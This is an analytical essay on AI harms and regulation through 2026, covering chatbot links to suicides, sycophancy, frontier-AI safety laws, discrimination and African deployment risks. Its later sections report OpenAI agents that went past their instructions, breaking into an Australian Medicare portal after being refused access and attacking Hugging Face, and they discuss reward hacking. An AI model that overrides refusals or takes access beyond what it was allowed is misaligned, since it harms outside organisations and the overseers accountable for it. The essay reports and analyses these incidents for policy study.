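In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a dangerous capability requires extra safeguards. The framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracked risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not risks to mental health. If a chatbot contributed to separate suicides, no single incident would be likely to meet the definition of severe harm.

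Apart from the framework, OpenAI's release process included tests of answers to questions about suicide and health, and the company describes its measures for suicide and self-harm as longstanding. But the tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night is not malicious, and the danger may build up over months without any single reply looking terrible.

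Responsibility for users' mental health was divided. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The people who tried out each new model by hand were specialists in designing its behaviour. In its account of the April failure, OpenAI names nobody with the authority to stop a release on mental health grounds, and mentions no clinicians, parents or young people among the testers.

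OpenAI gave clinicians a substantial role later that year. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that more than 90 physicians would advise the company and help evaluate its models. By October, more than 170 clinicians had contributed by writing ideal answers, rating replies and reviewing OpenAI's definitions. The company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

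OpenAI's October report does not mention parents, young people or people who have survived a suicidal crisis among those who helped. These groups might have raised problems that a psychiatrist would miss. For example, a teenager whose troubles begin at home may stop confiding in a chatbot that can alert his parents. Garcia instead testified to Congress in September 2025 that Character.AI had no mechanism to protect her son or tell an adult how much time he spent with chatbots, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

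### Age checks, parental controls and California's law

Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and in autumn 2025 said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. This is the simplest of the remedies and does not depend on how well the model replies, but the company has to know which users are under 18.

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applied its safety rules more consistently. It also introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, to apply teenage settings to people who had not given their age.

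Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the account and sets them up, and they don't protect adults. Three of the five people whose deaths appear in the first group of San Francisco cases were over 18.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. As passed, it requires operators to have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

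Nobody has shown how well these measures work in practice. Operators' first annual reports to the state are not due until July 2027, and they will count referrals to crisis services but not track whether the people referred were safer afterwards. OpenAI's tests measure what the model writes, not what happens to the person reading it. To measure the effect on users, independent researchers would need access to records of ordinary use, with strict privacy protections, and a way to compare similar users with and without a safeguard.

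Mathias Habib died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age estimates, and more than two months after it removed GPT-4o from the consumer app. If his parents' account is accurate, the newer safeguards failed even though his age was available to the chatbot. One contested case cannot show how often such failures happen. Habib lived in Lebanon, so California's law may not have covered him.

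### Did research miss the danger, or did companies?

Safety researchers can fairly say they described sycophancy in time. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2021 warning that training on human approval could produce it, and a 2022 demonstration. Their paper appeared in October 2023, four months before Sewell Setzer died and 18 months before Adam Raine did. OpenAI had already included the idea in its published rules by April 2025, but it had no release test for sycophancy and no rule that its testers' doubts could delay a launch.

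OpenAI's failure to act explains the April 2025 update better than a gap in research does. More papers on sycophancy would probably have made little difference, because managers already knew about the problem and gave more weight to users' ratings. This supports the claim that technical remedies depend on institutions. It also shows that the institutional change can be small, since OpenAI promised within a week to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

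Researchers had still left out the people most at risk. Sharma and colleagues treated sycophancy mainly as a threat to truthfulness, and their experiments involved no users in distress. Their paper showed that a chatbot might abandon a correct answer about rice production, but a manager reading it would have had to infer how the same tendency could harm someone considering suicide. Silva's count of safety papers suggests that this omission was typical.

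Character.AI is harder to judge. Garcia's main complaints were about sexual role-play with a child, the failure to warn any adult, and a weak response to talk of self-harm. Those dangers were foreseeable without research on language models, and a better sycophancy score would not have removed them. Her settlement also means that no trial will examine what the company knew. The San Francisco cases could reveal more about OpenAI, because the families can ask the court to order the company to hand over internal records showing who raised concerns about users' mental health, and when.

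## What safety laws and safety institutes count as a harm

California regulates companion chatbots under one law and the most advanced AI models under another, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026, and the European Union has a voluntary code for the most advanced models. The drafters had to decide which dangers, and how much harm, should oblige a company to act. Government institutes that test models have had to make similar decisions. Discrimination is only a small part of most of these decisions.

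### More than 50 people in a single incident

In the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

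- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every incident on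 the law's list involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true, except for a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

A threshold of fifty-one casualties is far lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. But as under that framework, separate suicides would not count together as a single incident, and encouraging suicide is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

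California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer," but its review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk." The state may therefore regularly reconsider which companies the law covers without reconsidering which harms it covers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of one template. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

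The main addition in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Audits begin in January 2028. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also shortened the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours.

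### The European code

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

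*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers to comply. Every company that signs must examine a fixed list of risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and the environment. These examples touch on the harms alleged in the ChatGPT lawsuits and in Memphis. The company then decides which risks on its own list are systemic, and it has no further duties under the code for the rest.

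An earlier draft gave rights a weaker position. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the draft's main list left out bias, discrimination and privacy, although the AI Act mentions all three. In a letter on the Center's website (2025), civil society groups complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final code requires companies to draw on these examples when they compile their lists, but discrimination is still missing from the list that every company has to examine.

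The chairs who led the drafting give a legal reason for the narrow scope. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination fits that reading poorly, because a crude program can discriminate too. The chairs drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies.

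Some evidence suggests that discrimination is related to capability. Bui and colleagues found that larger models were usually more biased against speakers of German dialects than smaller models in the same family. The code lists several features that can contribute to a systemic risk, and one is that the risk grows with a model's capabilities. If the pattern held for other groups, a company would find it harder to dismiss discrimination as an old problem, though it could still argue that the risk was not specific to advanced models.

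| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 training calculations | Same | Presumed to qualify above 10^25 |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Same | No fixed number; significant effect on the EU market |
| Discrimination | Not a trigger | Not a trigger | Company must consider it, then decides whether it is systemic |
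| Outside audit of compliance | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Not required |
| Reports from the public | Yes, about critical safety incidents | Same | No equivalent channel in the code |

### Ten thousand wrong refusals

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to decide who qualifies for benefits, and the system wrongly turns down 10,000 people. If the system is a small program built for that purpose, the two state laws and the EU code don't apply, because the underlying model is not advanced enough.

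If the agency uses a frontier model to read the applications, the model's developer falls under SB 53, but the harm is still too small to qualify. If each applicant loses $800 a month for a year, the total is $96 million, less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. The average loss would have to exceed $100,000 for the total to pass that threshold, and a court would also have to count a benefit that someone never received as lost property.

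Suppose that 51 of the applicants die because they cannot afford medicine. That is enough deaths to meet SB 53's threshold, but the law does not cover this kind of conduct. The model has not helped anybody build a weapon or escaped anybody's control, and a clerk who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or theft. SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to report the deaths, however many there were. The result is the same under SB 315.

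Some lesser duties in both laws might help the applicants' lawyers. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. The lawyers could check whether the developer had warned agencies against using the model for such decisions. An engineer who had noticed the errors would probably not be covered by the special protection for whistleblowers, which is for employees who deal with critical safety incidents, but other state laws might protect the engineer.

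Under the EU code, the developer would have had to consider discrimination before releasing the model, but it could have decided that wrong refusals were not specific to advanced models, since simpler programs make them too. Its duty after the refusals is firmer, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The developer might therefore have to report the refusals once it learned that its model had led to them. The shortest reporting deadlines are for other emergencies. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

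The agency would have no duties under any of these texts, although it chose the model, relied on it and sent out the refusals. The EU chapter applies to makers of models "and not AI systems", and the American laws apply to developers. A government needs a different kind of law to regulate the agency.

### The Chicago Crusader's objection

The Chicago Crusader, a Black newspaper, objected to SB 315 in October 2026, writing that its audits "ask only whether the machines might end the world" and ignore what AI is already doing to Black residents. It cited two people arrested by Detroit police after facial recognition errors, tenant scores that counted against people with housing vouchers, and Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail based on an alert from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. According to the paper, the software had labelled the sound a firecracker until an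 employee changed the label to a gunshot. Chicago paid Williams $500,000 in March 2026.

The complaint about the audits is exaggerated. The threshold is 51 casualties, far short of human extinction, and auditors check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. They do not estimate the danger. But the paper is right about the omission. An auditor who found evidence that a model treated Black applicants unfairly would have no duty to mention it. The law requires auditors to have access to expertise in frontier model safety but not in civil rights.

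Broadening the definition of harm would not meet the paper's demands, because facial recognition, gunshot detection and tenant scoring generally depend on specialised software that falls far below the 10^26 threshold. Even if Illinois added discrimination to its definition of catastrophic risk, these systems could stay in use as before. To cover them, the state would need a law that applies according to what a system is used to decide, however small the model. In line with this, the paper also calls on Congress to pass an AI Civil Rights Act and on Illinois to regulate software that lenders and the police use.

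The paper also says that nothing malfunctioned in the Detroit arrests and that the software did what its makers built it to do. That is hard to accept for a false match, since no developer wants one, but the claim fits ShotSpotter better. The paper reports that the city's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime after only about 9 per cent of alerts, yet police used the alerts as grounds to stop people. Better microphones might have raised that figure, but the city would still have had to decide how much an alert justifies.

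### Whether other laws cover these harms

Defenders of SB 315 can reply that discrimination is already illegal, and that an emergency management agency is the wrong body to investigate a landlord. SB 315 and SB 53 both leave companies' duties under other laws intact. One of the Crusader's own examples supports this reply. SafeRent, the company behind the tenant scores, paid $2.3 million, and this did not require a law on frontier models.

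Illinois also has a law on AI in employment, HB 3773, which took effect in January 2026. It bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion or dismissal, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. The Crusader accepts that the law bars biased hiring software but complains that it "only requires that we be told". This complaint undervalues the notice requirement, because a rejected applicant who does not know about the software has no reason to challenge it.

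HB 3773 has stronger enforcement than SB 315 in one respect, because somebody who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later be able to sue. Under SB 315, only the attorney general can seek penalties in court for breaches of the safety duties, and the law gives injured people no right to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The dates also favour the defenders, since the hiring rules took effect two years before the first audits can begin.

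But HB 3773 does not cover public benefits. Federal law gives people the right to a hearing if they are refused food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. This protects people who understand the refusal and can manage an appeal. If one of the 10,000 applicants wins, however, the others may never learn that the same software made the same mistake in their cases.

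In the EU, the rules on advanced models came first, with duties for developers of general-purpose models beginning in August 2025. The AI Act also treats software that decides eligibility for public benefits as "high-risk", along with hiring software and several other uses. Providers must manage the software's risks, use suitable data and design it so that people can oversee it. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

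An applicant whom an agency wrongly refuses in 2026 therefore cannot rely on the high-risk duties. However, EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, though an agency may try to avoid the restriction by having an official approve each refusal without really checking it.

Companies will be able to show that they comply with the high-risk duties by following technical standards. Chen and Metcalf note that a committee proposal in the European Parliament would have made these standards take account of fundamental rights, the environment and "sociotechnical aspects" of AI, but negotiators rejected it. So the reply that other laws cover the harm is fairly strong for hiring in Illinois but weaker for benefits in the EU, where the main duties will not begin until the end of 2027.

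### What the British and American institutes stopped calling safety

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In a January 2024 passage that Chen and Metcalf quote, the government called for "the sociotechnical infrastructure needed to understand the risks of advanced AI". In one of the institute's early tests, a chatbot gave a teenager different career advice depending on whether the parents were wealthy.

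In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. If so, bias had never been a large part of that work, and researchers and companies mainly learned from the announcement not to expect this to change.

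The United States went further that June, when the Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. The new centre was to test for demonstrable risks, with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as the main examples.

A government laboratory has good reasons to specialise. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent takes secret knowledge and secure premises, which civil rights groups do not have, and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission already enforces discrimination law. But when an institute stops working on bias, the government loses its best opportunity to find it early, because companies let the institutes test models before release, while an equality regulator usually learns about a problem after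 somebody complains.

The British institute still does some work on ordinary users, including research in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 on people who turn to AI for emotional support. The February announcement therefore does not fully describe the institute's work, although emotional support is a different subject from discrimination.

### Liz Orembo's case for deployment risk

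Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa thinks this choice of subjects leaves out most of what goes wrong in African countries. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or assisting a biological attack. Deployment risks arise when an organisation puts a system to use, and include exclusion, surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge. A model can pass every safety test and still do harm in another country, because the institutions around it are different.

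Her examples are credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot realistically refuse, welfare systems with no appeal, and medical translation that fails in untested languages. She argues that safety rules presuppose working courts, data protection authorities, reliable electricity and a free press. A company's transparency report is useful when a journalist can publicise it and a court can act on it, but it may change nothing where neither is likely.

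This is a good criticism of laws such as SB 53, which depend heavily on disclosure. But most of her examples are general, and she does not name the lenders or governments or give numbers. The most concrete example comes from a UN scientific panel on AI, which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". She does not name the language or the model, or say whether any patient was harmed.

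A nurse might ask a chatbot to translate "take this antibiotic twice a day" into a language with very little text online, and get a wrong translation. Testing the model on a few hundred medical phrases that native speakers had translated and checked would probably catch the error. A test for dangerous capabilities would not, because the model has not helped anyone make a weapon, and neither would a test of whether the model refuses criminal requests in that language, because the nurse's request is harmless.

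The mistake is therefore in the model, and a patient in Chicago who spoke the same language would get the same wrong word. The consequences depend on where the model is used. A hospital with an interpreter might notice the mistake at once, while a rural clinic might not have anyone who reads both languages. Because the mistake is in the model, the example is better evidence that safety researchers leave out certain people than that technical work cannot help them.

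The identity scheme supports Orembo's distinction much better. The software may recognise every face correctly, but a citizen can still object that she cannot collect her pension without it. No test of the model would reveal this. Credit scoring falls in between. A lender could test whether its program rejects market traders who would repay as reliably as salaried workers, but only if it has lent to enough traders to know. An institute that studies frontier models would probably never see the program.

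### Tests in Kiswahili, and two international meetings

The institutes have done some of what Orembo asks for. In 2025 several of them, with Kenya taking part, published *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint exercise that tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The safeguards held better in some languages than in others.

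Orembo writes that safety tests seldom include the relevant languages. The exception for Kiswahili does not refute her, because it is only one of about 2,000 African languages and among the most widely spoken. The choice of prompts also supports her, since a model could refuse every criminal request in perfect Kiswahili and still get a prescription wrong. Testing the institutes' existing idea of safety in more languages was worthwhile, but it is different from asking Kenyan nurses what they would want tested.

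Governments had a chance to discuss that idea in July 2026, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. By Orembo's account, the safety session was about making national rules compatible, so nobody had to settle what safety meant. The delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. South Africa wanted frameworks that reflected conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks. The UN panel's preliminary report gave them some support, finding that the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources.

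India had already tried a broader agenda at the summit it held in New Delhi in February 2026. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called the first in the series, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. India's summit had working groups on both inclusion and safe and trusted AI. Several AI companies made a voluntary commitment there to improve testing across languages and contexts. That could lead to the kind of medical phrase list that would catch the antibiotic error, but a voluntary commitment leaves open who will pay the speakers and who will see the results.

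Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford to build their own. It would pool experts, test imported models and gather evidence from civil society groups, which often hear about harm before officials do. This looks like the most practical way to cover more languages. It would be less effective against identity and welfare schemes, because the governments that run them would also fund the institute. To investigate those schemes, it would need a secure budget and the right to publish without government approval.

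### What regulators could require

Chen and Metcalf suggest that policymakers first ask of any new system what surrounds the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and who has power over whom. To show why, they cite a 2016 American law that required home health aides paid through Medicaid to record their location and activities in an app. Legislators hoped to reduce fraud and told states to keep the burden small.

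The designers built the app for a centrally managed workforce, but many aides take direction from the person they care for, and much of their work cannot be divided into tasks. Aides found the app burdensome and felt that the state was watching them and, in some cases, treating them as criminals. An engineer could have confirmed that the app recorded locations accurately without discovering any of this. Interviews with a few dozen aides and the people they cared for might well have revealed it before the app became compulsory.

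Such questions help only if somebody has to answer them. A legal duty to consult is one way to ensure this. Before letting a system decide on benefits, an agency would have to hear from people who claim them, publish their objections and give reasons for rejecting any. The EU code comes close when it recognises the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but only in its introductory recitals, not in a commitment.

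Legislators can reserve seats for particular groups so that an agency cannot invite only friendly ones. SB 53 does this on another subject, the planning of a public computing centre. If the state provides funding, a 14-member body will plan the centre, with three seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The legislature's leaders appoint these six members, rather than the agency responsible for the project. A state could set up a panel on benefits software in the same way.

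Rights of appeal would help people whom consultation failed to protect. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, which makes a decision easier to challenge but does not reverse it. Individual appeals also correct only a small share of errors when many people are affected. If one in ten of the 10,000 applicants appealed and 80 per cent of them won, 800 people would get their benefits and 9,200 would not. A stronger rule would require the agency to reopen all similar cases once successful appeals revealed a pattern.

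Somebody has to notice the pattern first, which is the best argument for public incident reports. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both require the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, although the Illinois law does not take effect until January 2027. But the definition of a critical safety incident excludes wrongly refused benefits, and both laws exempt the reports from public records rules. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois.

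Secrecy is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw or a way to make a weapon, but it is much harder to justify for the number of refusals that an agency later reversed. An agency could publish its refusals, appeals and reversals every few months, with separate figures for each language and for disabled applicants, without naming anyone. The agency might then discourage appeals to keep reversals low. A regulator could guard against this by regularly checking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

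## The 2026 agent break-ins and the people they reached

Technical safety researchers have long worried that a capable AI system might go beyond its instructions. In 2026, several AI agents did so while companies were testing or training them. The agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as visiting websites and running programs, entered real computer systems without permission and affected organisations outside the laboratories.

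The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier tests and training runs and found an older case in Australia.

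### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, has a website where researchers can look up statistics on medical services. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when the site refused it some information. The agent then obtained non-public files without permission. It was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

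An OpenAI spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage". The portal included patients' treatment only in its totals.

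For comparison, a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Albanese later called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

It is unclear whether the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had not, but Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Edison's article is a weak source, and Albanese said in September that there was no evidence of a wider compromise. The nature of the agent's contact with three other government sites is also unclear. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it "entirely normal", but Information Age later reported that the agent had first tried and failed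 to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both accounts can be true, since the attempt failed, but "normal" describes the attempt too favourably.

### Three months from breach to public notice

Most of these dates come from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | The agent enters the portal |
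| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
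| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to learn what its agent had done, then waited at least four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government by email. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

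The government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. The email had offered a briefing, but the agency took 12 days to contact the company. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Albanese said investigators would ask why. If the agent had copied patients' records, the patients would have gone more than three months without a warning.

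The delay may also have mattered to Hugging Face, because the Medicare breach happened about three weeks before the July attack. If OpenAI had noticed the breach within days, it would have had a reason to examine what its agents could reach before they attacked anyone else. Uber's managers had a similar warning, but they knew about it because they had caught some operators using phones.

### What remedy Australia has

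On 10 November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had technically broken no law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that nobody expects the company to face penalties.

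That day the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and set up an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to say immediately when their models "go rogue". The recommendation itself is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

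At parliamentary hearings in October, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a law that would make them report data breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. With a 72-hour limit, as for incident reports in Illinois, starting on 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That would still have been eight weeks after the breach, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The government plans six duties for AI companies, including maintaining safety controls throughout development and deployment, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. If that duty includes monitoring agents during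 tests, it could also shorten the time a company takes to notice a breach.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would avoid a difficulty with an ordinary hacking charge, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to break in. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the precautions were inadequate. In June OpenAI could have argued that it had no earlier incident to learn from, but that argument became much harder to make after July.

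None of the six planned duties would compensate the victim. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check the weakness, the Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and a minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. Unless OpenAI has privately agreed to pay for some of this, taxpayers have paid for the response to its experiment.

The government has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. That may justify withholding details of the weakness, but it leaves patients and the researchers who use the portal unable to check the official account of what the agent saw. Services Australia helped carry out the review, which examined the agency's own response.

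### The agent and the company that ran it

The breach fits the 2016 definition of an accident better than the Tempe crash did. OpenAI had a harmless task in mind, and its spokesperson said "our models took actions we did not intend". The Australian government adopted the researchers' vocabulary. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and its *Terms of Reference* attribute the incident to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task".

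Technical research explains that part of the case well. An agent rewarded for finding an answer may use any method that works, unless its training or environment prevents it. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly told the agent "no", and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A model that had learned to treat refusals as final would not have broken in.

But we can't learn from technical research who decided to connect a model to the internet without the usual safeguards, or who was supposed to watch it. OpenAI's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for people to follow one by one. Automated monitoring could help, but somebody still has to decide what should trigger an alarm and who can stop a run. A system safety engineer would see a control problem like Uber's, in which the people in charge received no useful feedback. Either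 a better-behaved model or tighter limits on its access might have prevented the breach.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so more research on models would not have led the company to send the email sooner. To shorten the delay after that date, OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and how soon, and Services Australia needed a better way to handle the warning when it came.

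### Sceptics and new allies

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal think people have drawn exaggerated conclusions from these incidents. They describe themselves as proponents of technological progress and claim no special knowledge of AI. By their account, the agents in the Hugging Face case had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody detected. They say OpenAI then deliberately switched off its standard safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing resources in a poorly secured test environment. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products that have reasonable safeguards.

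Most of this is compatible with what safety researchers say. The cheating they describe is reward hacking, which does not require an agent with a will of its own. The writers also say that every prominent incident involved a test designed to push a model to its limits. That does not fit the Medicare case well, because the agent was looking up health spending. They compare such tests to flights by prototype aircraft, but the comparison is less reassuring because agents got outside the test environment.

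Their warning about inflated claims is still useful. The agents in these two cases were internal models with weakened safeguards, so the break-ins are poor evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same, and even weaker evidence for predictions of human extinction.

Some campaigners for social justice reacted very differently. An August essay in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, called the uncontrolled race to build more powerful AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces". Its writer had campaigned for most of a lifetime on issues such as war and racism, and had once considered AI less urgent. The writer already understood AI's dangers in the abstract, but the break-ins "made the danger concrete".

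In September two longtime campaigners published a column in The Progressive, an American political magazine, calling for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. Developers would need licences, have to disclose serious incidents, and be legally responsible for preventable harm. Anyone seeking approval for a data centre would have to disclose its energy and water use and its cost to electricity customers. These proposals could help both an agency in Canberra and a household in Memphis.

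Two articles do not show that a whole movement has changed its mind. Several of their sentences are also almost identical, so they probably share an author.

The Common Dreams essay asks of any aligned system, "aligned with whom?" The writers in Breakthrough Journal similarly object that alignment assumes a single human will to align with. In the Medicare case the question hardly mattered, because neither OpenAI nor the government wanted the break-in. If OpenAI had told the agent to get the files by any means, the agent would have done what its developer wanted, and Services Australia would have had an even stronger complaint. The agency's objection rests on its right to refuse access, whatever the developer intended.

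### The safety movement's narrow base

The campaigners were joining a movement that had attracted few people like them. In April 2026, before these incidents became public, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. One protest is a poor sample of a movement, but when a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, their main complaints included "being too insular".

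Some of the field's insularity was deliberate. According to Transformer, people in the field feared that public attention might start a race to build the systems they were worried about, so they preferred to talk to researchers, executives and policymakers. The article names several groups that are directly affected by AI and among the least represented in the field, including women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi.

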